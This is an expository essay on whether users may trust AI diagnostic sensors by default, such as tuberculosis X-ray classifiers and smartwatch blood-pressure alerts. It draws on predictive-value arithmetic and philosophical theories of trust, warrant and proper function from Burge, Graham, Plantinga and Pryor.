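# Trusting the Outputs of Learned Sensors Without Independent Checks

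## Learned models used as sensors, and what it means to trust them by default

A learned model is a computer program whose mapping from inputs to outputs engineers have fitted to examples rather than written by hand. Some learned models act as sensors. They take in an image, a recording or another physical signal and produce a report about the state of the world, such as "tumour present" or "blood pressure probably high". Users treat such a report much as they treat a thermometer reading, which they accept or reject without being given an argument for it.

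Default trust means believing an output without checking it, unless there is a reason for doubt. People routinely trust their senses this way. They don't prove that their eyesight is reliable before believing that there is a cup on the table, though philosophers have long disagreed about what entitles them to believe it. Whether they may also trust a learned sensor by default depends partly on the general theory of such trust and partly on how the sensor comes to produce its outputs.

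### A chest X-ray classifier, from pixels to belief

Software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays is a good example because its users often have no second opinion at hand. *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*, part of the World Health Organization's (WHO) tuberculosis guidance, says there is demand for the software because many places lack staff trained to interpret the images and the accuracy of human readers varies widely. WHO has recommended such software since 2021 and announced the approval of six products in June 2025, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a repost of WHO's announcement.

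The computer receives an X-ray as a grid of brightness values. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes an early and well-documented chest X-ray classifier that used grids of 320 by 320 pixels. The classifier was a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps governed by millions of adjustable numbers. For each image, it gave a probability for each of 14 observations, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs.

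Training sets the adjustable numbers without anyone specifying what fluid around a lung looks like. The program computes a probability p that the finding is present in an image whose right answer y is on record (1 if present, 0 if absent). The penalty is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. If the finding is present, the penalty is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. An optimisation procedure then shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this batch after batch.

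A learned sensor's reliability therefore depends on the recorded answers used to train it, called the ground truth. Irvin and colleagues had 224,316 images from Stanford Hospital, far too many for radiologists to label afresh. They wrote a rule-based program that searched the summaries of the original written reports for set phrases and marked each finding as positive, negative or uncertain ("Cannot exclude pneumothorax" counts as uncertain). For consolidation, a clouding of the lung tissue, uncertain labels outnumbered positive ones by almost two to one, and the team tried several ways of counting them. The network thus learned to predict what a program had extracted from a radiologist's written report on an image. Such labels can differ from those radiologists give when they look at the image itself, and *VisualCheXbert* (2021) is an attempt to address this discrepancy.

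A network can do well on its training images by relying on peculiarities of that collection, so engineers test it on images held out of training. Irvin and colleagues tested their network on 500 held-out studies, using the consensus of five radiologists as ground truth, and compared it with three other radiologists. The network outperformed all three at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs. But the five radiologists worked from the same images as the network, so both would have missed a disease that left no trace on them. The evaluations that WHO reviewed came closer to an independent check, meaning a test against a source that neither depends on the model nor shares its errors. They compared the software's results with laboratory evidence of the bacteria, using images that the developers had never had.

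Tuberculosis products give a single abnormality score, from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1, which users split at a threshold into "tuberculosis likely" or not (Scott et al., 2025). People choose this threshold before a nurse reads "tuberculosis likely" on a screen and forms a belief about her patient. Lowering it raises sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, but reduces specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it leaves unflagged. WHO had each product set to 90% sensitivity for its review. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) reports that a screening project in the Tondo district of Manila developed its own method of choosing a threshold to suit local conditions.

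### What a positive report is worth

Suppose the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. It is tempting to conclude that a positive report is right nine times in ten. How often it is right, its positive predictive value, also depends on prevalence, the share of the people tested who have the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

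Take a clinic where 200 of every 1,000 people tested have tuberculosis. The software flags 180 of them, and it also flags 80 of the 800 healthy people, so 180 of 260 positive reports are right, or about 69%. Now move the same software, with the same threshold, to a screening van where 10 people in 1,000 have the disease. It flags 9 of them along with 99 of the 990 healthy people, and about 8% of the positive reports are right. A nurse at the clinic can reasonably believe that a flagged patient probably has tuberculosis. A nurse in the van who believes it will nearly always be wrong. (She still has good reason to send the patient for a laboratory test, since the flag has raised the chance of disease from 1 in 100 to 1 in 12.)

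These prevalences are plausible. WHO puts tuberculosis prevalence at 10–20% among people who come to a clinic with symptoms or risk factors, and below 5% among people screened. It adds that screening tends to find disease at an earlier stage, so sensitivity and specificity may also differ between the two settings.

The Apple Watch shows the same effect. One of its features applies a machine-learning algorithm to optical readings of blood flow and alerts wearers who may have high blood pressure. AAFP's *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* gives the feature's sensitivity as 41.2% and its specificity as 92.3%. Researchers combined error rates of this size with American survey data. According to University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* (2026), an alert raises the probability of high blood pressure from 14% to 47% for adults under 30, and from 45% to 81%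 for those 60 and over. Without an alert, the probability falls to 10% for the younger group and 34% for the older group, which is poor reassurance. A claim that a sensor is reliable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the output and the people the sensor will be used on.

### Three kinds of check

A clinic can check a single output by sending the patient for a sputum test. Before using the software, it can have the whole system tested on images with known answers. Once the software is in use, the clinic can follow up some of the cases and watch for a fall in accuracy.

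Regulators treat these activities separately. *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), a set of ten principles from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), calls for test data independent of the training data, testing under clinically relevant conditions, and monitoring after release. It also calls for developers to assess how people and the device perform together, including the risk that users rely on the device too much. None of the principles calls for a second test of every output. IMDRF's later draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), treats deployment, operations and monitoring, and real-world performance evaluation as separate steps.

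Trusting a learned sensor by default means using each output without checking it independently. A hospital can test a classifier for a year, audit it every month and still trust it by default, because nobody checks each reading when it is used. But monitoring accuracy also requires checking some individual outputs to get the right answers for those cases. A clinic that sends only its flagged patients for sputum tests will learn how many of its alarms are false, but nothing about the patients the software missed. Its staff check the positive reports and trust the negative ones by default, whether or not anyone decided that they should.

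### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen proposes that to trust a source in some domain is to have an attitude of not questioning what it delivers there. He counts eyes and watches among such sources. The attitude combines a disposition to accept the output immediately with a disposition to deflect questions about whether to accept it. A novice climber hanging from a rope relies on it even while she worries about it, but she trusts it once she stops thinking about it and can concentrate on the climb. Nguyen holds that people need to leave some things unquestioned because their minds are too limited to re-examine everything they depend on.

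Trust, on this account, is compatible with testing. The climber may have come to trust the rope through dozens of practice falls. Nguyen also imagines a researcher, Esi, who studies the failures of human memory, including her own, but still acts on what she remembers about her doctor's appointment without questioning that particular memory. Similarly, a radiologist might publish research on a classifier's errors and act on its flags the same afternoon.

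Trust in Nguyen's sense is harder to give up than default trust. Someone who trusts by default stops when given any good reason for doubt, while someone with the unquestioning attitude sets aside some considerations that would ordinarily count and stops only for stronger ones. This saves a busy nurse a great deal of effort, but it also makes the attitude dangerous. *Caveat Usor*, a paper that applies the account to AI, therefore pairs trust with vigilance, a readiness to suspend the attitude when signs of malfunction appear. Actively looking for such signs would be incompatible with trust. Vigilance helps only when errors leave signs that the user can notice, and an incorrect score on a chest X-ray looks the same as a correct one.

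Many philosophers hold that trust exists only between people, who can betray it, and that we merely rely on a rope or a program. Sanford Goldberg argues that people who feel betrayed when a phone fails feel betrayed by its makers. Nguyen replies that a climber with an old rope wonders about that particular rope after years of use, whatever she thinks of the manufacturer, and that the makers of machine-learning systems often do not understand how their systems work. His reply seems right, but the dispute is partly about how to use the word "trust". Nguyen's account concerns what trust is, and a person can trust in his sense whether or not that trust is justified.

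### Warrant, defeaters and opacity

Philosophers who study knowledge have a few terms for that right. One is warrant, the standing that makes a belief a candidate for knowledge. A woman who sees rain through the window has warrant for believing that it is raining, but a man in a cellar who guesses correctly does not. Likewise, a nurse who relies on a reliable classifier may have warrant for her belief about a patient, while a nurse who tosses a coin has none, even if the result is correct.

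Graham and Pedersen (2020), in *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement*, explain how the philosopher Tyler Burge divides warrant into justification, which comes from reasons the believer has, and entitlement, which does not depend on her having any. A woman looking out of a window has a justification for believing what she sees if she argues from the result of her last eye test. A toddler beside her has no such argument, yet Burge holds that the toddler's belief is also warranted, and that requiring reasons here demands too much of children, animals and even some adults. The same distinction applies to two nurses who see software flag a patient. One knows how the software performed in its evaluation and reasons from that to the patient, so she has a justification. The other has never heard of any evaluation and believes the flag anyway. If she has warrant at all, it is an entitlement, and it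 is disputed whether anyone can have an entitlement to the outputs of a machine.

Both kinds of warrant can be undermined by a defeater, which is information that removes or weakens the warrant for a belief. Someone who believes that a wall is red has a defeater when she learns that a red lamp is shining on it, even if the wall is in fact red. The WHO recommendation for the classifier covers patients aged 15 and over and images taken from the front or the back, so a nurse who learns that the patient is nine, or that the image shows the chest from the side, also has a defeater. People learn the defeaters for eyesight from childhood, but those for the classifier are set out in a document, and a nurse who has not read it can see one without recognising it.

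Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which here are the steps that matter to whether an output is right. The process is essentially opaque to her if, given her nature, she could not know them. Eyesight is opaque to the person seeing, who cannot follow the processing between retina and belief. The classifier is opaque to the nurse and largely to its makers, who know the training procedure and can read the code but cannot explain, in terms a radiologist would recognise, why its millions of parameters turn this image into a score of 83.

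Opacity alone cannot rule out default trust, since people trust their eyesight without knowing how it works, but it does make errors harder to find. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program: which algorithm it carries out, how the code implements that algorithm, and what happened on a particular run with particular hardware and data. Each helps expose malfunctions, and Creel argues that this matters most where there is no other way to verify a result. For example, an opaque classifier is less of a problem for a clinic that can check its results in a laboratory than for one that cannot.

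### Readings and testimony

The owner of a thermometer asks whether it is calibrated, in the everyday sense that its readings match the true temperature, while someone listening to a witness asks whether she is well placed to know and whether she is honest. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) takes this contrast between a "mere source" and an "informant" from the philosophers Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker. An informant can defend a claim or take it back. The abnormality score is like a thermometer reading in that it can be wrong but cannot be a lie, so theories that base belief in testimony on the speaker's intentions or sense of responsibility do not apply to it.

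*Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka, 2024) reports the conditions Ernest Sosa sets specifically for belief based on instruments. The instrument must in fact be reliable in the situation, and the user must have some non-arbitrary basis for assuming that it is, such as its track record or another person's word. Users also interpret what an instrument shows. Someone who sees a clock at 1:55:06 normally concludes that it is about five to two, and a nurse who sees a score of 83 has to know the threshold to interpret it.

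Models that answer in sentences are hard to classify as either instruments or testifiers. Petruzella observes that people argue with chatbots and accept their corrections, which nobody does with a thermometer. Iizuka suggests sorting beliefs based on a model's output by how the recipient takes that output. Someone who accepts it at face value treats the model as a testifier, and someone who interprets it treats the model as an instrument. On that approach, if a model generates the sentence "no sign of tuberculosis" from an X-ray, one user can take it as a reading and another as testimony.

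Recipients of testimony can also filter it, and Iizuka calculates how much that could help. If a is the probability that an output is true, and b is the probability that the recipient correctly tells true outputs from false ones, then a belief that passes her filter is true with probability ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]. With a source that is right 60% of the time and a filter that is right 90% of the time, this is about 93%. Iizuka leaves open whether people can filter AI outputs that well, since nobody yet knows whether false AI outputs show the same signs as human falsehoods. A nurse who cannot read X-rays can only guess whether an output is true, so her b is 0.5. The formula then reduces to a, which means her beliefs are exactly as reliable as the model, whether it outputs a number or a well-written sentence.

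## The view that trust rests on proper function

One family of theories holds that people may trust their eyesight by default because of what vision is for. The function of perception is to represent the surroundings accurately, and when it works properly, the beliefs it produces have warrant, even if the believer can't give reasons for them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism*, Alvin Plantinga's theory of knowledge is the most prominent of these theories.

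The proper-function view is attractive because it handles several awkward examples at once. Graham, in *Testimonial Entitlement and the Function of Comprehension*, mentions a small child who believes that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a screen. The child has no reasons to offer, yet the belief seems perfectly good. Now suppose that aliens kidnap a woman in her sleep, put her brain in a vat and feed it the signals of an ordinary morning. Almost everything she believes about her surroundings is false, but she is doing nothing differently, and it seems harsh to say that she lost all warrant overnight. Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp is the opposite case. A surgeon has secretly put a device in his head that gives him correct beliefs about the temperature. He is highly reliable, yet many philosophers doubt that he knows how warm it is.

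A theory that requires reasons excludes the child, and a theory that considers only present reliability seems to get both the kidnapped woman's brain and Truetemp wrong. A theory based on proper function gives the expected answer in all three cases. The child's vision is working as it is supposed to. The kidnapped woman's vision is too, but she is in a place where working properly does not lead to success. Truetemp's implant is accurate, but none of his own faculties is supposed to do what it does.

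### Burge on warrant without reasons

Burge argues in *Entitlement* that warrant requires reliability. Warrant helps to make a belief knowledge, he reasons, so it can never be what stops a belief from being knowledge. A belief that comes from an unreliable process is not knowledge even when it happens to be true, so if it could have warrant, warrant would sometimes mark an obstacle to knowledge. The same argument counts against theories that equate warrant with being blameless or with following good advice, since a careful person with defective eyes can meet both standards.

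He then argues that the warrant for ordinary perceptual beliefs cannot come from reasons. A reason is a proposition that could serve as a step in an argument, and a perception is not a proposition. When a woman looks at a cup, her visual system represents a body of a certain shape and size. This representation, like a photograph, cannot be a premise, so her step from seeing to believing is not an inference. Her belief gets its warrant from the whole process that runs from the light on her retina through the perceptual state to the belief, and she need not be able to describe any part of it.

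Not just any process will do. Burge requires a competence, an ability of the believer's own that connects her beliefs systematically with the things they are about. It must be reliable, and it must be working well on the occasion in question. If a malfunction happens to produce a true belief, the belief has no warrant, even if the malfunction produces true beliefs regularly. Nor does having a competence guarantee reliability: a basketball player can have a real ability to shoot and still be erratic. (He also answers the complaints that such entitlement makes it too easy to prove one's own senses reliable and that it conflicts with the rules of probability.)

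### Accuracy and survival

An inaccurate perception has failed in one respect, even if it helps the perceiver. A thing can fail only if it is supposed to do something. Burge concludes that perceptions have the function of being accurate and beliefs the function of being true, and he calls these representational functions.

He denies that these are biological functions like the heart's. Biological functions are all practical, in that they contribute to surviving long enough to reproduce. A rabbit that bolts at every shadow may outlive one that waits for a better look, so its perception is useful even when it mistakes a shadow for a hawk. A perception can also be accurate but harmful. Since a perception can fail to be accurate without failing at anything practical, its function of being accurate is not a biological one. In his view, evolution never selected for accuracy as such. It favoured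 whole packages of traits, in which speed or saving energy sometimes mattered more than accuracy. Vision scientists have found that human sight comes close to the best possible accuracy on several tasks in ordinary conditions, but the nature of perception did not guarantee this.

Graham (2014), in *The function of perception*, replies that reliable accuracy helps explain how animals survive and reproduce, so representing reliably can be a biological function. He says Burge has shown at most that what a perception represents does not reduce to its biological function. This seems right, because one harmful success or one useful failure does not settle what a thing's function is. A wounded animal's heart may pump blood out of its body, but pumping is still the heart's function.

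The representational standard applies only to things that perceive, and Burge requires more for perception than a response to light. An automatic door registers an approaching body, in that its state changes with the signal at its sensor. Perception also requires perceptual constancies, which are capacities to represent a thing's property as the same while the stimulation it causes changes. When a friend walks away, her image on the retina halves each time the distance doubles, yet she does not seem to shrink. A plate seen at an angle casts an oval image but still looks round. The visual system therefore has to separate the effects of the object from those of distance, angle and lighting.

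The test does not require consciousness. People with blindsight, who have lost conscious sight in part of their visual field through brain damage, can sometimes reach smoothly for a solid object there and open their fingers to fit it. Burge counts this as evidence of constancies. He does not draw the same conclusion when a patient detects motion without tracking it in three dimensions.

### Which conditions count as normal

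No way of forming beliefs is reliable everywhere, and a person can wander into a place full of natural illusions without losing her warrant. Burge therefore requires reliability only in normal conditions. These are the conditions that gave the perceptual state its content, and they need not be the most common or the best. For example, a state of the visual system represents roundness because states of that type have a long history of causal interaction with round things. If forming beliefs from such states is reliable in the conditions where that history took place, the perceiver keeps her entitlement wherever she goes.

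So the kidnapped woman keeps her entitlement, though she no longer has knowledge. Someone who has spent her whole life in a vat can also have this entitlement if the operators copied her stimuli from an ordinary environment. A brain whose signals never had any connection with bodies, shapes or colours would not share human perceptions, so it would have nothing to be entitled to.

Silins (2012), in *Explaining Perceptual Entitlement*, objects that we can explain perception's non-accidental reliability equally well without the doctrine that the environment fixes the content of mental states. If he is right, something else could determine which conditions matter, and natural selection is an obvious candidate.

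### Selected functions

Graham (2023) explains how selection can do this in *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions*. A heart pumps blood and makes a rhythmic noise. Only the pumping explains why animals with hearts lived to have offspring with hearts, so pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a side effect. Philosophers call this kind of selected function etiological because it depends on a thing's causal history. That history also determines what counts as normal functioning and normal conditions. A heart functions normally when it works the way hearts worked when their pumping kept animals alive. Normal conditions are the circumstances in which working that way had that effect.

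Something can work normally without achieving its purpose, as a car may run perfectly on a lift without taking anybody anywhere. It can also achieve its purpose without working normally, as when a doctor gets a diseased heart to pump by stimulating it artificially. But a selected function must have been performed at some point. If hearts had never pumped blood, pumping would not be their selected function. Inventions are different, since an inventor can build a machine for a purpose that no copy of it ever achieves.

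How often something must succeed at its function depends on the case. A sperm cell hardly ever fertilises an egg, but fertilising an egg is still its function. Hearts have to pump all the time. Selection weeded out the less reliable ones, so Graham describes their function as pumping reliably. He holds that most perceptual systems likewise have the function of forming true beliefs reliably. A belief from such a system has an entitlement when the system is functioning normally.

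This account lets Graham answer an objection about the brain in a vat. Reliabilists often say that the brain's beliefs have warrant because the same process would be reliable in normal conditions. A critic can object that this shows only that the process would give warrant in normal conditions, not that it does in a vat. Graham replies that to function normally is to work in the way that got things right, not just in a way that would succeed elsewhere, so the brain in the vat still meets a standard defined by truth. Meeting that standard supports some kind of warrant, but it doesn't make any of the brain's beliefs more likely to be true.

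A history of selection may also leave it unclear what counts as proper function. Winning (2020), in *Internal perspectivalism*, imagines mice whose hearing has adapted over many generations to the one band of sound that local hawks make. A mutation then produces hawks that are almost silent in that band, and a mouse fails to hear one coming. The mouse's hearing has malfunctioned if its function is to detect hawks, but it is working properly if its function is to detect predators that are noisy in that band. Both descriptions fit the same history of selection, and Winning argues that philosophers choose between them by intuition.

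### Plantinga's design plan

In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), which Graham quotes at length, Plantinga compares the mind with things that people make, such as a radio, a rope and an aeroplane. Each has a design plan, which specifies how it is supposed to work. A belief has warrant when the faculties that produce it are working properly in a suitable environment, when the relevant part of their design plan aims at true beliefs, and when beliefs formed under those conditions are very probably true. The condition about aims matters because part of a plan may serve another purpose. For instance, unfounded optimism might help a patient recover without giving her any warrant for being optimistic.

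The theory at first leaves open whether God or evolution produced the plan for human minds. Plantinga later argues that evolution could not have done so, because no naturalistic account of functions works. Graham finds those arguments entirely ineffective and adds that most philosophers today do not believe in God. The dispute hardly matters for machines, since we can identify the people who designed them.

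A more important difference is that a designer can settle a thing's purpose, plan and intended circumstances separately. A device can therefore work as planned, where its maker intended, and still fail to serve its purpose. Plantinga therefore needs a separate condition about probability, whereas on Graham's theory a thing has a function only if it has succeeded in the past.

Plantinga came to see that even these conditions are not enough for knowledge. Someone who glances at a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a true belief by luck. Michael Bergmann instead dropped the requirement of a suitable environment, which leaves a weaker standing that the brain in the vat can have. Graham combines these results into five grades of warrant.

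| Grade | What her belief needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | Her vision has the function of forming true beliefs reliably, is reliable in normal conditions and is now working normally. She may be in a vat. |
| 2 | She is also in normal conditions, though she may still be wrong. |
| 3 | Her belief is also true, because her vision worked normally in those conditions. |
| 4 | She also could not easily have been wrong. She would miss this grade if hers were the only real barn among dozens of painted fronts. |
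| 5 | Beliefs formed in this way are true in every possible situation. |

### Swampman

The standard objection to proper functionalism is the case of Swampman. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a log in a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of himself. Swampman has no designer or ancestors, so proper functionalism seems to imply that his eyes have no function and his beliefs no warrant, even though he finds his way around as well as Davidson does. Graham quotes versions of the objection from three philosophers. One of them, David Copp, supposes that the entire human species popped into existence out of thin air and holds that this would make no difference to epistemology.

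Graham begins with the moment of Swampman's creation, when Swampman is much worse off than Davidson. His childhood memories are false. He has never talked to the people from whom he seems to have learned things, and he has done none of the reasoning behind his apparent conclusions. If he seems to see a red ball, light from the ball has not yet entered his eyes.

Swampman can acquire functions of his own over time. Justin Garson has extended the theory of selected functions to cover things that persist without reproducing. For example, the brain keeps some neurons because of what they do and prunes others, and a person who learns by trial and error keeps the behaviour that works. Graham now prefers the organizational theory, which does not require selection and applies to systems that maintain themselves, such as living bodies. A part of such a system has a function if what it did in the past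 helped to keep the system going, and if the part is still there partly for that reason. Swampman's heart pumped blood yesterday, which kept him and therefore his heart alive, so pumping is now its function. His eyesight can acquire a function in the same way. In *Warrant, functions, history* Graham accepts part of the blame for the impression that his view requires natural selection, because he had emphasised it in earlier work.

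For some time after the lightning, then, Swampman sees real things although his eyesight has not yet acquired a function. Graham replies that most philosophers of mind who have considered the case think Swampman has no perceptions or beliefs with definite content until he has interacted with his surroundings for a while. He adds that it is unclear whether functions would take any longer to acquire. This reply works only if Swampman's perceptions and beliefs acquire content at the same time as his eyesight acquires its function, and it will not persuade a reader who is sure that he sees the swamp in his first minute.

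The reply also makes it easier for something to have a function. The organizational theory, as Graham states it, could apply to the parts of an android, or of a society such as South Korea's, if the android or society is a self-organizing system.

### Simion's objection

In *Perception, History and Benefit* (2016), Mona Simion argues that a history of biological benefit is neither necessary nor sufficient for the standing that Graham wants to explain. An animal might have excellent colour vision that never affected whether its ancestors lived or bred, and it is hard to see why its beliefs about colour should be any worse for that. Simion still gives functions a role, but she thinks that her opponents have applied the theory wrongly and that the benefit behind an epistemic norm should itself be epistemic. In later work, as Graham notes, she takes the relevant function to be producing knowledge.

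Graham has a good answer to half of this objection. On his account, benefit to the animal explains only how a process came to have its function. The standard the process must then meet concerns truth, so a process that had merely been useful would not give warrant. The other half is harder to answer. Graham says that a reliable process acquired by accident is "just a mutation", with no function and no normal functioning, and he would have to say something similar about the animal's colour vision. Simion's version avoids this problem. It also suits artefacts better, since instruments are not selected for accuracy through reproduction.

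### From the believer's faculties to a device

All these theories begin with faculties that belong to the believer, but a learned sensor usually runs on a separate computer. Burge accepts that seeing through glasses is part of a person's own competence. He does not count a truth-finding machine as part of that competence if a benevolent scientist has secretly connected the person to it. He leaves the cases in between open.

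On Graham's view, whether a device adds warrant depends on how the believer came by it. Truetemp's implant may have the function of detecting temperature, because somebody designed it to, but it has no function *for him*, so it adds nothing to the warrant for his beliefs. Organs grafted from an alien would add no warrant either, even if they had served the alien well. But if Truetemp discovered the implant and kept relying on it for years because it had proved right, his reliance would seem to acquire a function through learning, much as Swampman's eyesight does, and the implant could then add warrant.

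Burge's example of a belief about an X-ray machine offers another way to extend entitlement. Human vision probably represents only a body of a certain shape and size, not an X-ray machine as such, but a technician has learned to associate that look with X-ray machines. She can be entitled to her belief "that is an X-ray machine" if the association is reliable and grounded in the right way. A nurse might likewise learn to go straight from a score of 83 to "this patient probably has tuberculosis". But the technician sees the machine itself, while the nurse sees only a number, and whatever connects that number with the patient's lungs happens inside the software.

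Burge discusses computers in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). In the 1970s, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had shown that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to work through 1,834 cases that no person could check by hand. Some philosophers concluded that the theorem rested on an empirical claim about the reliability of programs. Burge compares the program with memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma yesterday uses it without first testing her memory and arguing from the results. Burge holds that people are entitled to rely on memory and other resources for reasoning unless they have grounds for doubt, and he extends this entitlement to the computer's printout.

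In Burge's view, then, people may believe the output of at least one machine without first arguing that the machine is reliable. The argument doesn't carry over easily to a sensor. Appel and Haken's program went through reasoning that they could have done themselves with enough time, and the entitlement is to rely on that reasoning. A classifier reports a fact about somebody's lungs that the nurse could not have discovered by reasoning, which makes it more like a thermometer than like memory. Burge's account of testimony doesn't help much either. *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) describes testimony as resting on two default entitlements, to rely on one's own understanding and on the rationality of one's source, and an abnormality score does not come from a rational source.

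Graham explains testimony by what keeps the practice going. He borrows a thought experiment from C. A. J. Coady about Martians whose reports are false whenever anyone checks them. Listeners would soon stop believing the reports, and speakers would then have no reason to make them. Ruth Millikan makes the general point that people keep responding to statements only because statements give them true beliefs often enough. Producing true beliefs in hearers is therefore a selected function of assertion, even though no one designed assertion to do this.

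Much the same could be true of instruments, with manufacturers in place of speakers. If thermometer readings had never matched the weather, people would have stopped using thermometers and shops would have stopped selling them. But this happens only if users find out when readings are wrong. The Martians' listeners catch false reports because they can go and look. Where errors stay hidden, people may keep using an instrument because it is cheap or fast, or because its reports sound confident.

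The pressure is also weak on its own. Graham points out that Coady's argument shows only that some reports are true, not that most are, so his own account of testimony also relies on listeners to filter what they hear. A 16-month-old stares longer at an adult who calls a cup a dog, and an 18-month-old may correct her. By three or four, children prefer speakers who have been right before. The entitlement rests on this whole capacity to understand and filter. A nurse who cannot read X-rays cannot filter individual scores this way, though she can learn that a particular product has a poor record.

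### What a learned sensor would have to satisfy

All of these theories require that the sensor's function be to report correctly about the world. Plantinga's model suggests that its makers' intentions could give it this function, while Graham's theory requires that the sensor be in use because its past reports were right. Which of these applies to an AI system is disputed. On either theory, intentions alone would not be enough to justify trust, since a sensor built to find tuberculosis may be bad at finding it.

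The sensor must also get its answers in the right way. Suppose most of the sick patients in a training collection came from one hospital, whose machine stamped a small mark in the corner of each image. A network that learned to look for the mark would score well on images from the same collection. Burge could explain what is wrong with this network, because its success has no systematic connection with lungs. Graham's theory has more trouble, because if normal functioning is whatever produced the past successes, the network is functioning normally. One can reply that its function was to detect disease and that it never really did so, but this requires choosing one description of the function over another, and that is Winning's problem about the mice.

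Perceptual constancy offers a partial test of whether a network's output resembles a perception or merely registers a signal. The output should stay the same when the same chest is imaged at a different exposure, at a slightly different angle or on another manufacturer's machine, and it should change when the disease does. A network that relies on a mark stamped on the image would fail if someone cropped the mark out. Passing would not prove that the network perceives anything, but it would show that the output depends on more than incidental features of the image.

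Someone also has to establish what the normal conditions are and whether the sensor is in them. In the screening van, where only about 8% of positive reports are right, the software may be working exactly as it did at the clinic. If the clinic counts as normal, a nurse in the van who believes that a flagged patient has tuberculosis might still claim Graham's lowest grade of warrant, which partly defends the nurse's belief but doesn't help the patient. A good success rate also doesn't automatically give knowledge. Burge considers someone who knows that nine-tenths of the balls in a drawing are red and so believes that the first one drawn will be red. The belief has warrant, but even if it is true it may not be knowledge, because it rests purely on statistics. A nurse whose only ground is the software's published accuracy is in a similar position.

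Finally, the nurse herself must be competent at judging what to believe from a score. She would need to have learned which scores to act on and which circumstances should make her hesitate, from cases in which she found out what was wrong with the patient. She cannot learn this if the clinic never tells her the results of her patients' laboratory tests.

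## Views that rest trust on appearances, on unavoidable assumptions or on reliability

Anyone who is sure that Swampman sees the swamp in his first minute needs a theory of default trust that doesn't depend on functions. Some philosophers hold that how things appear is enough to justify a belief. Others start from the fact that every inquiry has to take something for granted, and still others judge a source only by how often it is right. These theories look convenient for learned sensors because they don't require us to settle what a piece of software is for.

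### Appearances

Pryor's *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist* (2000) defends a view he calls dogmatism. If it looks to a woman as if there is a hand in front of her, that experience alone justifies her in believing that there is one. She doesn't have to know anything about her eyes, or first rule out that an evil demon is deceiving her. Pryor calls this justification immediate, because it does not rest on her justification for believing anything else. Evidence that the light is bad or that her eyes are faulty can still defeat it. Pryor uses "justification" broadly, to cover much of what Burge would call entitlement.

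Pryor argues that dogmatism is the natural thing to say about perception, and that philosophers should keep it until an objection forces them to give it up. Dogmatism also blocks a familiar sceptical argument, which assumes that people need grounds for thinking they are not being deceived before perception can justify anything. Unlike Burge, Pryor believes that experiences would justify beliefs however unreliable they were, though he doesn't argue for this.

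One of Pryor's examples closely resembles the X-ray classifier case. A driver sees that the fuel gauge reads "E" and believes that the car is out of fuel. Her justification is not immediate, because it rests partly on what she knows about cars and gauges. This is true even if she forms the belief at once, without any reasoning, because how quickly a belief forms is separate from what supports it. Pryor limits immediate justification to what he calls perceptually basic propositions, which a person seems to see are true without relying on seeing something else.

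Suppose a nurse sees the word "pneumonia" on a screen. Her experience represents a word on a screen, so according to dogmatism she is justified in believing that the word is there. To be justified in believing that the patient has pneumonia, she also needs justification for believing that the word is a sign of the disease, which is the point in dispute. After years of practice she may go from the word to the disease without pausing, but on Pryor's view her belief would still depend on that background justification.

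Pryor allows that training can change what a person's experience basically represents. Someone might come to see a painting as expressionist, and a radiologist might come to see clouding in a lung as directly as other people see a cup. It would be odd to say the same of the nurse, who has only learned what a word on a screen means. Pryor's view would apply more plausibly if software sharpened the X-ray until she could see the clouding herself, since the software would then work more like a pair of glasses than a gauge.

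Michael Huemer's phenomenal conservatism is more permissive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* gives his principle that if it seems to a person that P, then, in the absence of defeaters, she thereby has at least some justification for believing P. Such seemings need not be perceptual. If the word on the screen makes it seem to the nurse that her patient has pneumonia, then by this principle she has some justification for believing it, absent defeaters. Huemer argues that people base nearly all their beliefs on how things seem to them, so if seemings justified nothing, almost no beliefs would be justified, not even the belief that his principle is false.

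Critics reply that the principle justifies far too much. It would give some justification even to a visitor who finds any official-looking screen convincing, when the software behind it has never been right. Kriegel, in *The Limits of Experience*, asks why the mere feel of an experience should suggest that a belief is true. He argues that perceptual beliefs also need justified background beliefs that experiences of that sort indicate the truth. It is reasonable to want this from a nurse reading a screen, though it seems a lot to ask of a toddler looking at a ball.

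A further objection is that expectations can affect how things appear. Suppose the nurse sees the software's flag, looks at the X-ray and notices a cloudy patch she would otherwise have missed. Pryor compares beliefs that alter an experience to sunglasses, which affect what a person sees without being part of what justifies her belief. On that view, looking at the image gives her separate justification. But if she sees the patch only because the flag led her to expect it, she is counting one piece of evidence twice.

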